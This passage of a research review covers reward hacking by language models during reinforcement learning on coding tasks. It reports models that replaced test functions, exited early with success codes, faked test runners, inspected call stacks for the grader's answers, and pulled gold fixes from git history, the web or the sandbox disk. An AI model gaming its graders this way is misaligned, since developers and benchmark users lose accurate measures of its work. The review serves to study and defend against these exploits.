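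Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and the model never learned to hack in three runs of 300 steps against a judge that accepted these patterns very readily. Lyu and colleagues then taught it the patterns by mixing them into its fine-tuning data, in amounts that didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted them. Hacking then took hold in 12 of 33 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's starting rate alone in 2. In six further runs, each with two patterns that these rates ranked in opposite orders, exposure predicted the winner every time.

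These runs are the clearest evidence that neither the flaw nor the prior is enough to predict which hack a model will learn. However, they cover only one small model and patterns that the researchers had listed in advance, and a more capable model might find exploits that aren't on the list.

Lyu and colleagues also show that repairing a grader can fail to stop reward hacking. In four runs, they added a rule that made the grader reject one pattern. In two of these runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit took over as before. In the other two they blocked the exploit that had previously taken over, and a different one replaced it, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

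### Why exploits gain most on hard tasks

GRPO assigns each attempt an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it. Even the basic formula, the attempt's reward minus the group's average, gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rare in the group. The usual version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If k of the G attempts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. A rewarded attempt has the advantage

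(1 − k/G) ÷ (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

and a failed attempt has the advantage −√(k/(G − k)). For one successful exploit in a group of 16, this gives:

| The other 15 attempts | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 honest passes, 12 failures | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 honest passes, 7 failures | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 14 honest passes, 1 failure | 0.26 | −3.87 |
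| 15 honest passes | 0 | – |

Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which lowers 3.87 to 3.75 and 0.88 to 0.85. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the advantage of a rare success grows without limit as successes get rarer, while a task with no successes provides no signal. An impossible task is therefore harmless until one attempt passes by cheating, and that attempt then gets the largest possible advantage. *What Broke & Why* calls this effect a difficulty bias and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the lone exploit gets 0.94 and the one beside eight honest passes gets 0.44, which reduces the ratio between them from 4.4 to 2.1.

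Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that in one training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attempts with zero advantage for this reason rose from about 40% to 69%. When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from the task, but if a single attempt succeeds through an exploit, training reinforces the exploit.

An honest solution that passes gets the same advantage as an exploit in the same group, which fits the filter result that training preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers. Training favors hacking because of differences between tasks. On tasks that the model can't solve, only exploits earn reward, and because the model uses the same weights for every task, hacking can spread to tasks that it could have solved. Exploits often transfer more easily than solutions. A few lines that override a test function work on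 every problem that uses the function, whereas a correct sorting algorithm helps little with a graph problem.

Training is less likely to reinforce an unreliable exploit on tasks the model can easily do honestly. If a judge accepts an exploit half the time, the exploit does better than average on tasks where 20% of all attempts pass, so training reinforces it, but it does worse than average where 65% pass, so training suppresses it. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs, a hack took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

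Easy tasks don't give this protection when a hack earns more than honest work. In Prime Intellect's writing tasks, using the word "silver" earned a hidden bonus on top of the visible score for following instructions. Hacking spread fastest when the model had to satisfy every instruction to get any visible credit, which it almost never did. "Silver" then appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 or 51 steps when the visible score was perfect from the start, because only the bonus distinguished one response from another. It took 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve its visible score. Banning the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver", encouraged the hack because it made a high visible score harder to reach.

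### Exploits that models found unaided

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced an environment in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to reward hack without being told to. The tasks are medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace this function by defining its own. The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting.

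Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. At that rate, a run with 256 attempts per step has a 90% chance of including at least one such attempt in its first 10 steps. Hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run, but only after 80 to 100 steps. Most of that delay probably came from the slow growth of a behavior the model had already tried. On new problems, the trained models hacked in about 79% of attempts, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The researchers had changed the function's name for this evaluation, so the models hadn't simply memorized the name. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of attempts.

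Supporters of the environment view can point to the contrast between 79% and 0% in copies of the same model, and supporters of the selection view to the presence of the behavior before training. The discovery view is consistent with both facts. However, the final hack rate was only about 21% in a single run whose prompt explained that the function raises an error when a test fails, so some of the hacking in the main runs may have depended on the vague description of the function.

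Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the same kind of access to the test function, also without suggesting that they use it. They chose models that predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that earlier training of this type couldn't have taught the hacks. Both models followed the same course in five repeated runs:

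- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many attempts rewrote the test function, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution failed, so they earned little.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After step 25.** The models went back to rewriting the function, and the new versions printed results without checking them. These passed.

After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% for copies trained without access to the test function. Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking". That label may be too strong, since a test function with real checks could be a legitimate attempt to supply tests. In either case, the models were writing test functions from the start but still had to find a version that earned reward.

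Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest rewards were scarce. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They then limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to the update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. Lowering the limit changed neither the flaw nor the starting model, so a count of the flaws in an environment, or of the hacks in a base model's samples, would have missed the difference.

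Larger models can also find hacks without being told about them. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, ordered to encourage exploration. Both models learned to hack. The researchers had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Kimi never found the hacks on SWE-Fixer, a set of bug-fixing tasks, so it never learned them there. It was less inclined to hack at the start than GPT-OSS, but the researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for it.

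### Exploits that researchers hinted at or taught

One model can learn to hack a flawed environment while another improves honestly in it. In *Countdown-Code*, a model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number in one file, and a second file checks the expression. The model can edit both files. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at arithmetic.

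The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to hack. Fewer than 200 hacks were enough to change the outcome for some models. At their peak, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80 to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during the same reinforcement learning.

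The checker was equally open to tampering in all of these runs, which counts against the strong version of the environment view. The examples may also have influenced which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its hack without examples, changed the target number to match an expression it could write, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checker in nearly every hack. But Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and didn't hack, so reinforcement learning does not always amplify a hack that a model has seen in fine-tuning.

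A further experiment varied the models' prior tendency to hack by changing the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of attempts whether the share was 5, 10 or 20%, but it reached that rate sooner when the share was larger. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which was about 19% with the smallest share and 45 to 52% with the other two.

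A low chance of discovery can mean that a model doesn't know an exploit or that it knows one and rarely tries it. EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, helps separate these explanations. Every problem description contains a disguised hint, such as a log or an error message, from which a model could work out the exploit. In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, these hints had little effect on the Qwen 3 models unless the prompt also asked them to look for hacks. Some apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts at a solution that passed tests that weren't thorough.

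EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS tried them more readily. This comparison involved only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that GPT-OSS would have learned to hack faster in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs.

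The best-known experiment with real production tasks also described the exploits to the models in advance. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on vulnerable coding environments from the company's own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe two versions of the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one, the prompt described the hacks, and in the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents about them, such as invented news articles and research papers. The hacks included an object that counts as equal to everything and a command that ends the program with a success code before the tests run. Models that learned these hacks also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

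According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts about them. If so, a flaw in a production environment can go unused for a long time. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that such environments reinforce hacks a model already knows, but it can't show how often a model would find them on its own.

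Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on competitive programming problems with three built-in loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most strengths of the KL penalty. The prohibition probably mattered less than the information that came with it. Prime Intellect saw something similar when it told a one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals. The model's use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction.

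Documents helped less than prompts. After training on about 70,000 of them, models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%, but they almost never used the hacks on coding problems unless the prompt encouraged hacking. In the reinforcement learning that followed, with two runs per model, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. When a configuration error combined the documents with the descriptive prompt, all four models learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also had to choose harder problems to get consistent hacking, as the GRPO arithmetic would suggest, and had to encourage more exploration in the runs that used only documents.

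GPT-OSS-120b failed to learn hacks that documents had described to it, yet in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments it found hacks that nobody had described. The tasks, loopholes and training settings all differed, so the contrast has several possible explanations. It does show that a model's chance of discovering an exploit isn't the same in every environment.

### Estimating the danger before training

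Researchers can test the discovery view by estimating, before training, how likely a model is to find an exploit, and then checking whether the prediction holds. Without such an estimate, critics could object that the view fits any result, because its supporters can always say that a model that isn't reward hacking hasn't found the exploit yet. Lyu and colleagues could make the estimate with 4,000 samples for each set of problems because they had made the exploits common. A natural exploit may be far too rare to measure with that many samples.

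EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate such small probabilities. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, have the copy write reasoning that leads toward them, and give the opening of that reasoning to the original model. This makes exploits frequent enough to observe. The researchers then correct for how rarely the original model would have begun that way. Early in training, the estimates are still too low by orders of magnitude.

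Deng and colleagues instead predict when hacking will take over, using a simulator fitted to a few training runs of a smaller model. After ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11%. Estimating the median from five runs of the larger model itself gave an error of about 24%, because hacking takes over at very different times even when the training recipe is the same. More attempts per prompt tended to make hacking take over earlier, as the discovery formula would suggest. Putting easy problems first tended to do the same, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few correct solutions competed with the hacks.

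These forecasts concern the start of hacking, and the exploit that takes hold first may not last. In three of Lyu and colleagues' six runs with two patterns, the second pattern had displaced the first by step 300, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most attempts in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. The model also has to keep trying that pattern. In another of the six runs, the model had already stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and the first exploit remained dominant.

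## How coding graders are fooled

Most training environments for coding agents come from the history of public software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method. A builder finds an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a later change to the project resolved. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository from before that change, called the base commit. The builder holds back the project's own fix, called the gold patch, and a set of tests that fail at the base commit and pass once the fix is in place. When the agent finishes, the grader runs these hidden tests on its work, and usually some older tests to check that nothing else broke.

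Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind, and found faults in every part:

| Part of the task | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Instruction | It named the block of code to change, which gave away part of the fix |
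| Match between instruction and tests | The tests expected the name "Sample", but following the instruction produced "Sample.app" |
| Hidden tests | They covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing passed |
| List of tests that must pass | It named a whole file, so one unrelated failure sank a correct patch |
| Copy of the repository | Its stored history let agents recover the fix |
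| Grading program | It ran in the agent's own workspace, using software the agent could have replaced |

Some of these faults only deprive honest agents of reward, but others let an agent earn reward without fixing the bug. In an overview for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, Hamin and Edelman divide such cheating into grader gaming, which exploits a gap in the scoring, and solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer.

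### Code that works only for the tests

A test runs the submitted code on particular inputs and checks the results, so it doesn't show whether the code works on others. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, one patch that passed was supposed to rewrite database queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. The fix is to test inputs that the patch's author couldn't have listed. Random inputs work only if the grader draws new ones each time. One patch in a coding agent's training data checked for the fixed seeds that the tests used to generate random numbers and returned stored answers.

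Code can also check whether a test is running. A patch from an earlier attack by Claude Sonnet 4 inspected the call stack, the chain of function calls in progress, and behaved differently inside two particular test functions. The grader checked only the code's behavior during those tests. Rajan confirmed that an additional test caught the exploit, which failed it while the gold patch passed. A patch that looked for the testing software itself, instead of two named tests, might still detect the new test. The grader would have to call the code from an ordinary program to catch such a patch.

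When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the call stack, the chain of functions that had called it, for the correct result the grader had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. The grader needed to keep its answers and timer where the submitted code couldn't reach them. More test inputs wouldn't have helped, because the grader would have calculated those answers in advance too.

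Some graders check only the form of the result. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task involving compressed snapshots in which the test compared only the lengths of two pieces of compressed data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code shortened one of them by cutting off its end, which left invalid compressed data. A test that decompresses the result would catch this.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collects 3,632 successful exploits from 331 environments. In 2,243 of the exploits, the submission passed without any real logic, and in 312 it included code that never ran, added to satisfy a checker that scans the program's text. The prompt had told the models to look for exploits, so these counts describe the graders better than the models' unprompted behavior.

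A grader that checks outcomes can also pass an agent that didn't do the intended task. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, an agent has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but the grader checks only for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. CAISI found that GPT-4o had flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, instead of exploiting the flaw. Hamin and Edelman counted such successes in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs for the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer code in at least 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in at least 0.2%.

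### Tests that never run or never count

An agent that can write to the test files can change the expected outputs or skip failing tests. CAISI found five models doing this on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often. The edits didn't raise their scores, because the grader restores the original test files before running them.

That repair covers only the test files. In one task, the bug caused a check inside the program to fail under certain conditions. o4-mini disabled the check instead of correcting the data that triggered the failure, and it passed because the grader had no test of the correct behavior.

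Agents can also tamper with the software that runs the tests and reports the results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) mentions a configuration file that makes the test runner report every test as passed, and METR saw o3 replace an evaluation function with one that always reported success. Dan and colleagues showed that restoring the test files doesn't prevent this. Their scripted agent got full marks without changing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

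Dan and colleagues now take only the agent's patch from its workspace and grade it in a clean copy of the environment. This also caught exploits by real agents. In three of the tasks, Gemini couldn't download a software library, so it faked either the records or the stored files that the build relied on. Its work passed in the agent's workspace but failed in the clean copy. A fake library inside the patch would still be present in the clean copy, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches.

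A submission can also stop the tests from running. A program returns an exit code when it ends, and zero means success. If the grader checks only this code, a submission can pass by exiting with zero before any test has checked it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) left this loophole in 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, and told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about both the loophole and hardcoding in the prompt. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking in nearly every attempt by the end. Because the prompt described the hacks, these runs don't show how readily a model would find them on its own.

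In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that early exits and skipped tests had become widespread during a frontier model's training on coding tasks.

The fix is to require a recorded pass for every test on a list, so that a test that never ran counts as a failure. The record also has to come from somewhere the submitted code can't write to, or the code could forge it.

### Fixes copied from the project's future

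The answer to a task built from a real project already exists. Builders usually copy the whole repository and move it back to the commit before the fix. Git, the standard system for recording a project's history, doesn't delete later versions when this is done, so the fix may still be in the copy. An agent with network access can also look it up on GitHub. The hidden tests check whether the code works, so a copied fix passes them.

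In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit for Cursor, a coding software company, in which a model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and extracted it from the repository's history in 9%. Of its successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix. When Cursor replaced the history with a single commit and blocked all network access except to approved sources of software packages, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

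Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all runs, but closing the openings lowered the success rate by only 14 percentage points, so Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues saw the same pattern when a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. In training, a grader that checks only the finished code would reward copying a fix as much as writing one, even on bugs that the model could have fixed itself.

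Gui's experiment tested whether models look for the fix when there is none to find. He chose 20 tasks from three large projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, that models solved on some attempts and failed on others. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times. The sandbox had no network, Gui had removed all future commits from the history, and the agents could read files but not change them. He sorted their attempts into three levels of severity:

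- **Low.** The agent looks for later commits through ordinary version-control commands, or tries to fetch the fix from the network.
- **High.** The agent searches Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to.
- **Critical.** The agent leaves the repository and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probes the sandbox itself.

Gui didn't count browsing the full history with a routine command, or writing down a fix the model remembered from training.

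Nearly every model made such attempts, often after an honest effort had stalled. Gui gives no overall rate but lists the attempts by model and task. The two MiniMax models each searched on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six, and Kimi K2.7 on one. No model searched on two of the easiest tasks in the full set, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

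Some of these attempts may have been legitimate. Gui rates listing the installed libraries as critical, but he concedes that it was reasonable on one task about a build failure. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 each made only one of the ten attempts, both on that task. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's finding that Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in more than half of its runs. Jain used well-known public tasks and an open network, and notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

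Gui also argues that models learned to search for answers by training in environments that leaked them. That is plausible, but his experiment involved no training, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a general habit of looking everywhere for help.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured how often models tried to find or reconstruct the fix and how often they succeeded. They removed future commits from 300 tasks in nine programming languages and ran three open models with and without network access. Without the network, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still tried in 91% of runs, about as often as with it, but its success rate fell from 79% to 34%. These rates aren't comparable with Gui's, because Ludwig and colleagues count code written from memory as a shortcut. Changing the sandbox can't remove a fix that the model remembers, which is one reason to build tasks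 from private or newly written code.

Files left beside the task can give away an answer too. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the agent must find a secret string, and the grader checks only whether the string is right. CAISI discovered that agents had found one in a configuration file that contained it by accident. Removing the file fixes this flaw. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists filenames, folder paths and timestamps as other sources of hints.

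Sometimes a clue reveals only that an answer exists. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with the copy of the program installed in its sandbox. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### What stronger tests can and can't stop

Stronger tests try more inputs or examine more of the result, so they can catch code that behaves wrongly, such as the table of queries or the truncated data. A copied fix passes every test that the gold patch passes, so stronger tests can't catch it. More tests also don't help if the submission exits before they run or a fake test runner reports the results. Preventing these exploits requires changing what the agent can reach and where the grading takes place.

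Tests written in advance, before seeing any submissions, miss a lot of wrong code. Yao and colleagues audited passing submissions by having a model read each one, look for a requirement the code may have missed and write a test for it. The test counts only if the gold patch passes, the submission fails and a second model agrees that the instructions require the behavior. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens tests in advance, caught only 9.9% of the submissions this audit rejected. Yao and colleagues' own advance tests caught 13.4%. Adding tests based on a few sampled submissions per task raised the figure to 72.4% on the remaining submissions.

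A drawback of the shared tests is that the individual audits had rejected only about half of the submissions these tests rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions, which the agents could reasonably have read in another way. Auditing every submission separately avoids some of this problem, but their figures imply that each audit costs about $9. That may be affordable for a benchmark, but probably not for a large training run, which can produce thousands of passing attempts in a single step.

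New tests can also break a task. Rajan had a model write 105 tests to block known exploits, and 65 of them failed on the gold patch. Adding such a test without checking it can make the task impossible to solve honestly.

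## How many coding tasks reward wrong solutions

A task is hackable if its grader accepts at least one demonstrated wrong solution. To count hackable tasks, an auditor has to find solutions that pass and then decide which are wrong. Auditors in 2026 used different methods for both steps, and their headline figures range from under 1% to nearly 100%.

### Checking every exploit against the real fix

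Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all bugs in the Python projects Astropy and Django. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which the prompt labeled as the fix to avoid. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches it proposed, 25 passed the tests, and these covered 14 of the 49 tasks.

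The June 2026 version of the audit counted all 14 tasks as hackable, or 28.6% of the 49 audited. The November version also checks whether the passing patches are wrong. Five of them matched the gold patch in a text comparison that ignores spacing and comments. For the other 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote probes, short scripts that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each probe on the gold patch and on the attacker's patches. Two more patches gave the same results as the gold patch on every input, and 18 differed on at least one. Three tasks had no wrong patch left, so the hackable share fell to 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

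On one Django task, the tests accepted three patches from Sonnet 4, two of them wrong. The bug concerned memoryviews, Python objects that give access to binary data, and the real fix converts them to bytes. One wrong patch returned the text "memoryview" whatever the object contained. The other converted the data through a text encoding, so it crashed on binary data that isn't text, the case described in the bug report. The correct patch used a different function that does the same thing as the real fix.

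With the same prompt, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found hacks on more than twice as many tasks. Its figures here are averages of three runs:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs named in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

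When it could see part of the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, but not always the same ones. Across all three runs, it hacked 35 tasks, or 71%. The measured percentage of hackable tasks is therefore a lower bound that rises with the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

The rate fell to 32.0% without the gold patch partly because Sonnet 5.5 then often wrote the real fix. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it had the gold patch and knew what to avoid. If a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes may be the fix. Sonnet 5.5 named one of its supposed exploits "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)". It may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing the fix for a Django bug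 from a one-line hint. That bug is one of the three tasks Rajan's check removed.

A model in training wouldn't see the gold patch, so 32.0% is closer than 57.8% to what it could find. But even the attacker without the gold patch had instructions to cheat and could read the tests, which coding environments normally hide.

A patch can also differ from the gold patch without being wrong, so the last column of the table counts a task only if a patch gives a different result from the gold patch on an input named in the bug report. This rule excludes some obvious cheats. One of Sonnet 4's Astropy patches works only for a property called "bar", the name used in the test, but the task doesn't count because the probe found no difference on an input from the report. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had accepted a genuine hack. The other three had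 accepted only borderline patches, such as one that handles an empty list, the case in the report, but not other empty collections. The 16.3% is probably the best estimate for this attacker. Nobody has read Sonnet 5.5's patches this way.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

An attacker's patches show what could pass the tests. Rajan also examined patches that had passed the tests and were written by agents whose task was to fix the bug.

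SWE-smith created coding tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and released 5,016 records of agents' attempts that had been used to fine-tune a coding model. Only attempts that passed the tests were kept, so the tests acted as a reward even though this was not reinforcement learning. Rajan excluded patches identical to the gold patch, took one patch per task from 12 projects, and got usable probe results for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold patch on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It considered 91 harmless, for example because they returned the same items in a different order, and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the gold patch did.

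Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing those verdicts and judged more patches wrong. Both models judged 56 patches wrong (6.4%), and 92 (10.5%) were judged wrong by at least one.

Rajan repeated the procedure on training data from R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes to public projects. The first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%). One set a web cookie for every subdomain even though the user had chosen the option that should prevent this. In a third collection, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts were wrong (2.3%). The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym percentages would be slightly lower if they included the patches that matched the gold patch exactly.

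Many of these wrong patches probably passed by accident. Seven of the nine in Nvidia's data were incomplete fixes or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could earn the reward without addressing the bug report. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening tests, reports a similar pattern on SWE-bench. About one in five "solved" patches were wrong, and 75% of the errors were faulty logic or incomplete fixes. The SWE-smith data do contain active exploits, including the patch that recognized the tests' random seeds, but Rajan doesn't count them separately from accidental passes.

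### Tests and verdicts written by models

No person labeled any of the training-data cases. To limit the effect of wrong verdicts, Rajan had the reviewer consider only patches that had already behaved differently from the gold patch when probed. The reviewer could decide that such a patch was acceptable, but it could not reject a patch that the probes had cleared.

Rajan's attempt to repair hackable tasks shows why this precaution matters. Most of the tests that Sonnet 4 wrote to block known exploits failed on the gold patch, some because of elementary mistakes. One test expected an HTML-encoding function to decode characters, and another passed the same argument to a function twice.

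A model judge then predicted whether each test would block its exploit. Running the tests could settle 61 of the cases in which the judge predicted that the test would block the exploit, and the judge was wrong in 30 of them. In 14 of those the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it let the exploit through. Even in the runs where Rajan had discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without that filter, the judge classified 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed just one of those repairs.

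The June version had relied on such verdicts when it reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. Rajan also found that a later run had overwritten a results file without producing an error message, so most of the new tests in the filtered runs targeted the wrong exploits. The current procedure runs each test on both patches and accepts it only if the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. After a wider search of the SWE-smith data, Rajan had 324 wrong fixes and valid new tests for 290 of them.

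### Why models pass hackable tasks more often

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan checked this with the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 tasks in its first run, and the submissions' pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The match with June's 28.6% of tasks is a coincidence. Of the 134 submissions, 130 passed the hacked tasks more often than the others. When Rajan picked random tasks with the same mix of difficulty, the gap was this large in at most one of 2,000 draws.

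Most of this gap is between tasks that models can pass and tasks that they can't, either because the bug is hard or because the tests reject correct fixes. An attacker can demonstrate a hack only on a task whose tests it can pass. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch, right or wrong, through the tests of 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. The gap between those 32 tasks and the rest is 27.1 points, which is almost as large. The original gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models hacked the hackable tasks or benefited from their weak tests.

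To isolate the effect of weak tests, Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that were equally difficult and equally passable. When one attacker run determined which tasks counted as hackable, 9% of the random sets produced a gap at least as large. When only the 29 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in at least two of three runs counted, 1.4% did. This is some evidence that weak tests raise pass rates, but it is based on few tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests of 39 tasks in at least one run and hacked 35 of them, leaving only four passable tasks without a known hack.

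The correlation also can't confirm that an audit has found the right tasks. June's 14 tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions had passed them more often than the other tasks. But random sets of equal difficulty have a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three tasks without a wrong patch cut June's gap to 7.6 points.

### Why other audits give different percentages

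Yao and colleagues counted passing attempts instead of tasks. They used TestJack, their method of writing new tests for each submission, to check 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five benchmarks, and rejected 34.4% of them. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch, partly to avoid weak tests.

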